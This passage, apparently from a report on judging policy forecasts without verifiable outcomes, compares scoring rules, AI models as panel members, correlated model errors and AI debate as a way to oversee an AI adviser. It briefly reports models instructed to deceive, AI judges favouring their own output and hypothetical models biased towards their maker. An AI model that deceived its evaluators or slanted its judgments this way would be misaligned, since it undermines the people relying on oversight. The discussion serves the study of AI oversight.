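When events will not settle a judgment, several methods score members against someone else's judgment instead. Whose judgment is used matters most for a member like B, who gives the rules a 99 per cent chance of averting more than 1,000 deaths when A gives them 40 per cent and C gives them 30. Suppose B is right and has understood how the rules work, but her colleagues cannot follow her explanation.

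### Predicting the other team

In reciprocal scoring, the organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that do not communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. The organisers can pay her within days, because they need only the other team's answers. She knows that those answers come from able people who are trying to be accurate, so her best guess at what they will say should be her best guess at the truth.

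This reasoning is circular, and it could also support a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If Anna and Bob say zero, Charlie would lose the prize by saying anything else. All three saying zero is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. All three saying 100 million is also an equilibrium, as is all three saying 500 million.

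Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by further assuming that Anna always does the serious modelling, that the others know someone in the group does, and that everyone believes serious work leads to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

But that argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. In the version that Karger and colleagues recommend for use, a forecaster is paid according to how close she comes to the other team's median, and one hard worker among twelve can't move a median. If everyone else says zero, zero is still the best answer. Karger and colleagues expect the gentler prize to produce more effort in practice, and suggest other safeguards against laziness, such as requiring visible contributions to team discussions and having outside judges rate the forecasters' reasons. Those safeguards may well work, but they depend more on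 supervision and professional pride than on the equilibrium.

### Does it produce good forecasts?

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that events would settle. They asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. They told one group that they would compare its forecasts with the actual outcomes, using a Brier score, and another that they would compare its forecasts with those of a panel of superforecasters. In each of these groups the five best forecasters would win $100. They told a control group that five people drawn at random would win the money. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

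The table gives the median error in each group, on a scale where zero is the control group's average error and lower numbers are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few terrible forecasts raised its average.

| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error of full distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
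| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The reciprocal-scoring and Brier-scoring groups did not differ detectably on best estimates (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On full distributions, the reciprocal-scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier-scoring group (p = 0.03), which matters to a ministry that needs probabilities.

Some of the improvement over the control group may have come from the wording of the instructions and not from the scoring rule. Participants in the reciprocal scoring group were told that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, while the control group was told that they would receive the basic fee regardless of accuracy. Participants also had a link to the same public data for each question, so the experiment could not show what happens when one person knows something that the others don't.

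The other study, in August 2020, dealt with questions much closer to the ministry's. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks estimating American deaths from COVID-19, first under existing policies and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Members worked alone for four days before they could see their teammates' forecasts and discuss them. The two teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in their pooled forecasts. A $20 billion vaccine prize came last.

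Karger and colleagues take this match as evidence that the method gives stable rankings. It is much weaker evidence that the rankings are right. Let *θ* be the true effect of a policy, *s* an error that both teams make, and *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> the errors that each makes separately. The gap between their estimates is

$$(\theta+s+e_1)-(\theta+s+e_2)=e_1-e_2.$$

Comparing the two teams' answers cancels out the error they share, so close agreement shows only that their separate errors are similar. Both teams could draw on the same epidemiological models and news stories, and both earned money by predicting each other.

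Their forecasts of total deaths did contain a large shared error. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 the median was 110,000, and the forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that deaths would exceed 300,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by late September.

The teams may have ranked the policies well anyway, since someone can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still know which measures slow it. Later research on similar policies matches some of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order above every other single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real American ones.

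In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not, although they put the average difference at only 15 per cent. Asked about reasons for departing from their true beliefs, seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Three thought they might have information that the other team lacked.

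### The member who is right alone

Those three were in a mild version of B's position. Suppose the ministry uses reciprocal scoring and pays each member $1,000, less $1,000 times the square of her distance from the other team's median. B expects that median to be 35 per cent. If she is right and reports her true belief of 99 per cent, the gap is 0.64 and she earns about $590. If she reports 35 per cent instead, she earns the full $1,000. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who thinks others lack her information is "incentivized to ignore it".

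Their remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. In their example, a forecaster knows of an untranslated article in an uncommon language. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 per cent. The forecaster can then assume that the other team knows what she knows.

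But one reader can't shift a median by herself. On average only five of the 50 would find the article, so it would affect the team's answer only if those five could convince most of the others. They probably could, because anyone can read a translation. Someone on the other team may also discover B's mechanism, but she will have as much trouble explaining it as B does, so her team's median will stay near 35.

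Members may also care about the truth for its own sake. Karger and colleagues include this in a formal model, in which a forecaster gives weight *α* to being close to the truth and weight *π* to being close to everyone else's average. Her best forecast is then

$$f=\frac{\alpha\,T+\pi\,M}{\alpha+\pi},$$

where *T* is her estimate of the truth and *M* is the average she expects from the others. In the model, each forecaster gets her own unbiased clue about the truth and has nothing else to go on. She has no reason to think that the others' clues point anywhere different from hers, so *T* and *M* are equal and she reports what she believes. Larger prizes then do nothing but good, since they make her work harder to get a precise clue.

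For B, *T* is 99 and *M* is 35. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth does, she reports 51 per cent. If it matters nine times as much, she reports about 41 per cent. So a ministry that raises the prize to get more effort from everyone would also move its best-informed member's report further from what she knows.

### Rewarding more than agreement

Economists have long known that people paid to agree will report what they expect others to know, and have designed subtler payments. In *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, each member answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than the group predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. Members also earn a reward for predicting the shares well.

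The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Those who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. Each member should therefore expect the group to underestimate how many people share her true opinion, which makes that opinion the best one to report. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

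B doesn't reason this way, because she knows that hardly anyone shares her view. Suppose she is the only member of a panel of 20, or 5 per cent, to answer that the rules will avert more than 1,000 deaths. If the panel predicted that 10 per cent would give this answer, she scores −0.69. If it predicted 2 per cent, she scores 0.92. Her score depends on how many dissenters her colleagues expected, and a member in her place who gave the same answer because she believed in an imaginary mechanism would get the same score.

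*Peer prediction* methods score people by comparing their answers in ways meant to reward honesty. A recent version could help B more, because it scores her written explanation as well as her number. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They score one model's answer by how much it helps a separate, often much weaker, model predict what another participant said. If the weak model gives A's answer a probability of *P* before it reads B's answer, and *P*′ afterwards, B's score is ln(*P*′/*P*).

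A better-informed participant can do well under this rule, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often tell where others will go wrong. If B explains the mechanism and why most specialists would overlook it, her answer may make A's answer of 40 per cent easier to predict. Without that explanation, she would probably lose. Suppose the predictor initially puts the chance that A will doubt the rules at 60 per cent. If it reads only that B is almost certain the rules will work, it lowers its estimate to 40 per cent, and B scores −0.41. If C's doubts raise the estimate from 60 to 75 per cent, C scores 0.22.

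Qiu and colleagues also ran a test close to B's situation. They took four copies of one model and instructed some of them to deceive. The deceivers scored worse than the honest copies when they were a minority, but better when they made up half the group or more. With a much weaker model as the predictor, honest copies kept their advantage when half the group was deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor does better because it can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

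The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The antibiotic proposal is partly a question of biology, but it depends just as much on what thousands of doctors will do.

#### Markets that settle themselves

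*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) changes whom the members try to match. Members forecast one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organisers treat the last forecast as if it were the truth and pay earlier members for how much closer to it they moved the market. The last few members receive a flat fee.

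The last member has seen everyone else's forecasts, so her answer should be a better proxy for the truth than an ordinary member's. The gap between her report and the earlier ones also matters. If a member's forecast is hidden from the person she must match, she will hedge towards what everybody already believed. If that person sees her forecast and reports next, she may exaggerate to influence him. Neither hedging nor exaggerating helps her if enough independent information arrives between their reports. Members also have little to gain from laziness, because repeating the previous forecast doesn't improve it and so scores nothing.

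Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, assuming that members start from the same beliefs and receive separate pieces of evidence, none of them overwhelming. They also assume that later members can work out from a forecast what evidence lay behind it.

B's case violates the last two. Her evidence is overwhelming, and her colleagues see a forecast of 99 per cent without knowing whether it comes from insight or from the overconfidence she showed on the seed questions. If the market stood at *q*<sub>0</sub> before her forecast *q* and finally closes at *r*, she earns

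$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}.$$

Suppose a member moves the market from 35 per cent to 99 per cent, her honest forecast. She earns 0.78 if later members understand her and the market closes at 95 per cent, but loses 2.09 if they don't and it closes at 40 per cent. Repeating the 35 per cent would earn her nothing, so she does better by forecasting honestly only if she is more than about 73 per cent sure of persuading them.

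The market also needs a lot of people. To score an average of 20 members on their forecasts and pay ten a flat fee, the organisers would set a one-in-30 chance of closing the market after each forecast. Few ministries could find 30 independent specialists in antibiotic resistance. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments with real forecasters, since their results so far are mathematical.

### Forecasting an evaluator's conclusion

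All of these methods make B's score depend on people who know less than she does. The ministry could instead pay members to predict the conclusion of an evaluator they all trust to investigate more thoroughly than they can. A thorough investigation is expensive, so the evaluator would investigate only a few questions, chosen at random after the forecasts are in. Because members don't know which questions will be chosen, they have a reason to take every one seriously.

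*Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment in which forecasters predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books, would conclude about statements on the Industrial Revolution. One statement was that Britain's legal climate had favoured industry more than continental Europe's. She then investigated a random sample of the statements. Volunteers from a mailing list for people interested in forecasting experiments predicted her conclusions well, while paid crowdworkers did worse than her own guesses before she began her research.

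The trial was small and exploratory. Van Nostrand read some of the forecasters' comments before she reached her conclusions, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were trying to predict. For the same cost, the better forecasters provided about 72 per cent as much value as paying her to investigate more statements. The cost per question might fall with many more questions, because she would not have to do any more work.

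A ministry that received 40 AI proposals a year could use the same arrangement. It might commission six-month inquiries into two of them, chosen at random, and have its panel forecast for each of the 40 how many deaths an inquiry would conclude it had averted. The investigators wouldn't observe the rejected option either, but they could interview doctors, rerun the adviser's model and spend weeks with B.

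B would then need only one group of people to understand her, and they would have time to listen. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the inquiry would follow her explanation and put the probability at 95 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance that it would not follow and would say 35 per cent. Under the squared penalty, her best forecast is the weighted average of the two, 71 per cent, which is well below her true belief but far above the forecast she would give under reciprocal scoring. If no human inquiry could follow the mechanism, her best forecast would again be 35 per cent.

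One suggestion from the Van Nostrand experiment is to ask forecasters for both a prediction of the evaluator's conclusion and their own belief. Someone who predicts the evaluator accurately and still disagrees evidently understands the evaluator's view, and may know something the evaluator does not. The ministry could add this to any of the methods with almost no extra work. B could collect her prize for predicting that others will say 35 per cent and write 99 beside it. She would earn nothing for the second number, so a careless or biased member could write 99 as well, but B could give her honest view without losing the prize.

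#### Waiting for a better judge

If people can't follow the mechanism, a later AI system might be able to. In the discussion of his essay *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting tools, proposed having a future AI system grade today's recommendations. A person or an AI system recommends a strategy today, and in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator of the time grades it on a numerical scale. Forecasters predict the grade now, so decision-makers can use their predictions straight away. Instead of fixing a date, the participants could also wait until an AI system passes an agreed standard of trustworthiness.

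This method gives B the best reason to be honest, provided she believes that the future system will notice the same things she does. The future system would also have records of what happened after the decision. But it would still have to estimate how many people would have died under the option the ministry rejected, because even a very intelligent system could not observe that. A single grade for a strategy would also mix the strategy's effects with judgments about what matters, so the ministry should ask for an estimate of deaths averted instead.

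The rest of the panel would have to predict the conclusions of something far more capable than they are. Karger and colleagues' first experiment is discouraging on this point, although they don't discuss it. Participants could win $100 by matching the superforecasters, but on some questions they came no closer than people without that incentive. For example, the superforecasters' median for new COVID-19 cases in India was about 75,000, while the participants trying to match them said 122,000 and the control group said 117,000. The gap in ability between A or C and a future AI system would presumably be much larger, and A and C would have no reason to expect the system to side with B.

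Members also have to believe today that the grade will be fair. They don't know which company will build the evaluator, or whether it will have been trained on the same material as the adviser and make the same mistakes. Somebody will have to decide that it deserves more trust than earlier systems, even though its reasoning may be harder to follow. If the ministry knew how to make that decision well, it could use the same test on its current adviser.

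## AI models as members of the panel

The ministry can add today's AI models to the panel rather than wait ten years for a better AI judge. The models would answer the same questions as A, B and C, and the same seed questions would determine their weights.

Organisers can test a model far more thoroughly than a person. A human expert rarely answers more than about 20 seed questions, so luck has a large effect on her weight, whereas a model can easily answer a thousand. Software can write many of these questions. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, fills question templates with data series such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The ministry could do the same with its infection register, though many of the resulting questions would be closely related. The calibration score also becomes harsher as seeds are added, so the organisers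 would have to use the same *N* for models and people.

Models may also follow reasoning that people cannot. The complexity theorist who could not read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by herself used AI to help her read it. If A and C can't follow B's explanation of how the rules would work, an AI member might be able to check it for them.

### How well models forecast

In July 2026 several AI systems became "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity around November.

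The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

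Another problem is that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer, so a system can score well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price and that none, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten it. The ministry's panel will have no market price to copy when it estimates how many deaths to expect under untried rules.

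A contest with current human forecasters had a similar result. In summer 2026, ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap could easily be luck (p = 0.935), and a year earlier it was 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were all still human.

So if the panel's questions resemble the ones in these contests, the best AI systems deserve seats at least as much as most people do. But the contest questions are mostly about events a few weeks or months away rather than the effects of new rules over five years. Nobody has shown that AI systems or human superforecasters can predict those effects.

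### Weighting a panel of models

Jiawei Zheng and Jiazhen Zhang tested weights on panels of models in July 2026, in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They call their method Cooke-style, but it uses a different score. Each model spreads its probability over the possible answers to an exam question. Its weight in a subject depends on the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answers on that subject's seeds:

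$$w_i\propto\exp\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln p_{ij}\right)=\left(p_{i1}\,p_{i2}\cdots p_{iN}\right)^{1/N}.$$

Here *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that model *i* assigned to the right answer on seed *j*. The weight is therefore proportional to the geometric average of those probabilities. A model that typically assigns 80 per cent to the right answer gets twice the weight of one that assigns it 40 per cent. Cooke's calibration score is a p-value and can easily differ a thousandfold between two members, so his formula comes much closer to giving weak members no weight. The logarithmic score also applies to each answer separately and is a proper scoring rule, which Cooke's calibration score is not.

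The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with up to ten possible answers each. A confident mistake is a wrong answer to which the model or panel assigned a probability above 70 per cent.

| Method | Three frontier models: correct | Seven unequal models: correct | Seven unequal models: confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% | 3.3% |
| Majority vote | 87.0% | 84.2% | 5.0% |
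| Equal weights | 86.0% | 83.8% | 1.8% |
| Log-score weights | 88.0% | 87.8% | 1.8% |

Weighting made little difference with three frontier models, and on an easier exam the methods were within half a point of each other. With seven models of unequal ability, weighting scored four points higher than equal weights, but this only raised the panel to the level of its best member, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The panel's main advantage was that it made fewer confident mistakes than Claude alone. Equal weights achieved this too, because averaging makes most answers less confident.

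Zheng and Zhang then added deliberately bad members. Some answered at random, some always chose the same option, and some were confidently wrong. As the share of bad members grew, accuracy fell sharply under majority voting and steadily under equal weights, and it held up best under log-score weights.

In a harder test, three real models shared a panel with five fakes that were reliable in every subject except economics, where they were confidently wrong. With equal weights, the panel got 67 per cent of the economics questions right. Giving each member a single weight for all subjects raised this to 85 per cent, and giving each member a separate weight for each subject raised it to 89 per cent. The method could catch the fakes because the seed questions included economics. A model that gives sound answers about everything except policies that enrich its maker would keep its full weight unless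 the seed questions included such policies.

Separate weights for each subject also need many seed questions. With five per subject, they did slightly worse than a single overall weight (85.9 against 86.5 per cent), and with fifty they did slightly better (87.4 against 86.8). A ministry whose human panel members answer 20 seed questions in all should probably give each member one weight rather than separate weights for prescriptions and deaths.

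Exam questions are a fair test of whether seeds can expose a bad member and whether a model's stated confidence is informative, but they reveal much less about policy advice. Every exam question comes with a list that contains the right answer, while the most serious flaw in the antibiotic rules may be one that nobody has listed. Exams also mostly test what is already known, and a model may have seen the answers in training. A model that knows the textbook account of how resistance spreads may still be unable to predict what thousands of doctors will do when the ministry tells them to wait for a test.

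### Questions that divide economists

A better test of judgment about policy comes from the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly asks leading economists whether they agree with statements on topics such as trade, taxes and health care. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, asked 15 models from five companies about 885 of these statements and compared the answers with 45,983 responses from 179 economists. The models chose from the same five options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

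The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45 per cent (Grok 4.1) and 65 per cent (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. These figures measure agreement with economists rather than correctness, because nobody knows the right answer to many of the questions. The models matched the economists less often when the economists were divided, which is when a ministry most needs advice.

Some models' stated confidence was a poor guide to how well they matched the economists. Grok 4.1 matched them least, yet its confidence averaged 8.4 out of 10. GPT-5.2's confidence was much closer to its results, averaging 67 per cent against a match rate of 64 per cent. By a standard measure, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists. However, for 12 of the 15, Gürdal and Torul found no significant link between the ambiguity of a model's written reasoning and its stated confidence.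 The ministry should therefore set an AI member's weight by its results on seeds and ignore how sure it sounds.

The models also leaned towards approval. On questions about health, education and welfare, they answered "agree" 72 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the economists. The economists could abstain and the models could not, which may explain part of the gap.

### Lenient and partial judges

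Models also tend to be generous when they grade research. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, gave 11 frontier models short descriptions of 120 management studies and asked them to predict which of four journal tiers each was published in. The models were right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, and they chose the favourable tiers too often. A majority vote of journal editors and board members was right 42 per cent of the time. Gong and colleagues also trained a small model on thousands of past publication decisions, and it was right 59 per cent of the time, so the leniency is not inevitable. But journal tier is only a rough measure of quality, and a health ministry has no record of thousands of past reforms to train on.

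Asking for numbers instead of grades would not remove the problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o and Claude and Gemini models of similar age 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On average, the three models overstated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Newer models may be better, and the organisers can easily check by asking a model for the chance that the rules avert more than 1,000 deaths and, in a fresh session, for the chance that they don't. If the two answers add up to 115 per cent, the wording is affecting the forecast.

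A model may also favour its own work. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) had three models write recommendations from official reports on care homes, foster care and child protection, then rate how closely each recommendation matched the report's human-written one. They conclude that GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ gave higher scores to their own output.

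The judges may just have agreed on which recommendations were closest, a simpler explanation that their figures allow. Averaged over the three sets of reports, all three judges ranked GPT-4o first when the writers had no example to follow and Command R+ first when the writers had one. No automatic score, including those from AI judges, correlated above 0.5 with the ratings of human specialists, which is the more useful finding.

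### Why ten models may count as two

Shared errors don't cancel in an average, so adding models to a panel helps only if they make different mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a simple way to think about this. Each model's error has a part that all the models share, perhaps because they learned from similar data, and a part of its own. If any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* equally good members are worth

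$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges on a labelling task, which gives

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18.$$

At that correlation, a tenth judge would raise the figure to 2.21, and no number of judges could raise it above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on less than one.

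Other measurements suggest that this is common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98 per cent of questions, but the vote could not show which one.

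Estimating unfamiliar quantities is the task most similar to predicting deaths. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of 15 small models on such estimates had correlations of about 0.65, after limiting the effect of extreme cases. Because the models tend to make the same errors, combining their estimates doesn't help much. Asking one model the same question thirty times doesn't help much either, because its answers vary around an average that is itself wrong.

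Spiro measured an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the three models' forecasting errors, and contrasted it with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That comparison is probably unfair, because some of the 0.77 reflects how unpredictable the events were rather than how alike the models are. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same events would surprise both.

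The economists' panel gives a more direct comparison with people. Pairs of models gave the same answer 69 per cent of the time, and pairs of economists 39 per cent. The models almost never chose "strongly agree", which left them fewer ways to differ. If answers were picked at random in the proportions each group used them, two models would match about 44 per cent of the time and two economists about 28 per cent. But the models' answers were also more strongly correlated than the economists' (0.65 compared with 0.37).

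Choosing models from different companies may not solve this. In Gürdal and Torul's data, two models from the same company agreed 71 per cent of the time, and two from different companies agreed 69 per cent of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested groups of five models chosen to be as different as possible. These groups gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than other groups of similar ability, and the difference could have been due to chance.

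#### Counting the models as one member

The Classical Model scores each member separately, so it doesn't adjust for members that are nearly the same. Suppose the ministry adds ten almost identical AI models to a panel with A, B and C, and each model does as well on the seeds as A. Together the ten models get 84 per cent of the weight, although they provide little more information than one of them would.

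The organisers can avoid this by averaging the models' forecasts and then scoring the average on the seeds as a single member. Suppose each model has a typical error of 1,000 deaths and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8. The average of ten models has a typical error of about 906 deaths, and ten more models would reduce it only to 900. Suppose the organisers instead add one human expert whose typical error is also 1,000 deaths but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with each model's. The typical error falls to 858 if she counts as one member among eleven, and to 778 if she gets half the weight.

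That gain disappears if the expert gets her estimate from a chatbot. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched and found no clear sign that the models had pulled people's forecasts towards their own. But the study had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and regular Metaculus forecasters are probably less easily swayed than a busy doctor on a ministry panel. The risk of members copying a chatbot is another reason to collect their private estimates before they consult anyone or anything.

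### Relatives of the adviser

The most dangerous shared errors are those that an AI panel member has in common with the adviser. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes the general problem. If something in the adviser's training leads it to overestimate how readily doctors will follow the rules, a model with the same training is likely to overestimate it too. The ministry would then see a second AI system arrive at 7,000 deaths and mistake this for independent confirmation.

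Suppose the ministry thinks a proposal is 40 per cent likely to be sound. An independent judge endorses 80 per cent of sound proposals and 20 per cent of unsound ones, so her endorsement should raise the ministry's estimate to 73 per cent. An AI model closely related to the adviser endorses 95 per cent of the adviser's sound proposals and 80 per cent of its unsound ones, because it misses most of the flaws that the adviser misses. Its endorsement should raise the estimate only to 44 per cent. If three such models endorse the proposal and the ministry treats them as independent judges, it will conclude that the proposal is 98 per cent likely to be sound.

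Seed questions may not reveal that a panel model is related to the adviser. If the adviser is very capable, a related model will probably do very well on them and receive a large weight. The organisers can give several hundred seed questions to the adviser and to each candidate model, and exclude any candidate whose errors closely match the adviser's. This would catch some related models that nobody had identified, such as one that another company had trained on the adviser's output. But two models might make different errors on infection counts and still make the same mistake about a new mechanism.

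Excluding every model from the adviser's own company is a sensible minimum, because it removes the members most likely to share a bias in that company's favour. It does much less about mistakes that come from data every company uses, so the ministry should also calculate the human members' pool separately and, if the AI members are much more favourable than the people, find out why.

An objection from a model related to the adviser is stronger evidence than its approval. In the example, the related model rejects 5 per cent of sound proposals and 20 per cent of unsound ones. Its rejection should therefore lower the ministry's estimate of the probability that the proposal is sound from 40 per cent to 14, the same as a rejection from the independent judge would. The ministry should keep models related to the adviser out of the pool but still ask them what is wrong with the rules.

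## Debate and AI critics as help for reviewers

When an AI model objects to the antibiotic rules, the ministry still has to decide whether the objection is right, and the objection may be as hard to follow as the proposal. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests a way to make such objections easier to judge. Two AI systems argue against each other in front of a person, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes in terms the person understands.

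### How a debate narrows a dispute

Debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information and so wins.

Suppose a judge asks two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare all destinations, because if one were better than Bali, Alice could have won by naming it at the start.

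A debate follows a single line of argument, even if the full case for an answer has thousands of branches. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice who can't evaluate a champion's moves can still watch two champions finish a game and count the score.

Their mathematical example is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 170. She also has to say how many are below 500. If she gives the correct number, 95, she is claiming 75 in the upper half. Bob knows there are only 73, so he challenges that half, and Alice has to divide it again. After about ten divisions they are arguing about one number, such as whether 851 is prime. The judge can settle that by multiplying 23 by 37.

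In an idealised debate with perfect players, this kind of narrowing lets a judge who can make only quick checks get the right answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the computation would take an astronomical number of steps. Irving and colleagues offer this result only as an analogy. Their method works with human judges only if, as they assume, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this holds.

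"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge, a simple program, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59 to 89 per cent when two debating systems chose which pixels to reveal. This shows that opponents can direct a limited judge to useful evidence. But the debaters could not lie about the pixels, so the experiment did not test how well a judge resists false statements.

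Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. In most experiments, the researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. In *open consultancy*, the system defends its own answer. The ministry is now in an open consultancy with its adviser, which wrote the rules and several hundred pages arguing for them.

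Debate and consultancy differ in how much a reviewer has to trust the model. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes the hope that a debate will end with a person who understands why an answer is correct and hardly has to defer to the model. A consultant can succeed without giving the reviewer that understanding, as long as the reviewer believes it.

### Do people judge better after a debate?

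*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., October 2026) reports an experiment with people recruited online. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely paid for research into them and gave up. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants instead questioned a single copy, which defended whichever statement the researchers had assigned it.

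| | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73.4 |

Debate improved accuracy (p = 0.028), but consultancy did not. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. The consultant was about equally persuasive in both directions, correcting 16 of the 39 people who were wrong and misleading 18 of the 41 who were right. People who heard the consultant also gained the most confidence.

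The truth had an advantage in debate on these questions, but the result is modest. The debate group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and guessing would match or beat its final score about one time in eleven. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The questions were about facts that anyone could look up, which makes them much easier to debate than a five-year forecast.

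Combining several judges' votes seemed to help. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate with each other before giving a final answer, which raised their average confidence from 66 to 71 but left their accuracy at about 62 per cent. This is another reason to collect private estimates before any discussion.

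### When the adviser is usually right

A review procedure is worth using only if it improves on simply accepting what the ministry's adviser says. That would be easy if the adviser were wrong half the time, since believing it would be no better than tossing a coin, but the adviser is presumably right more often than that.

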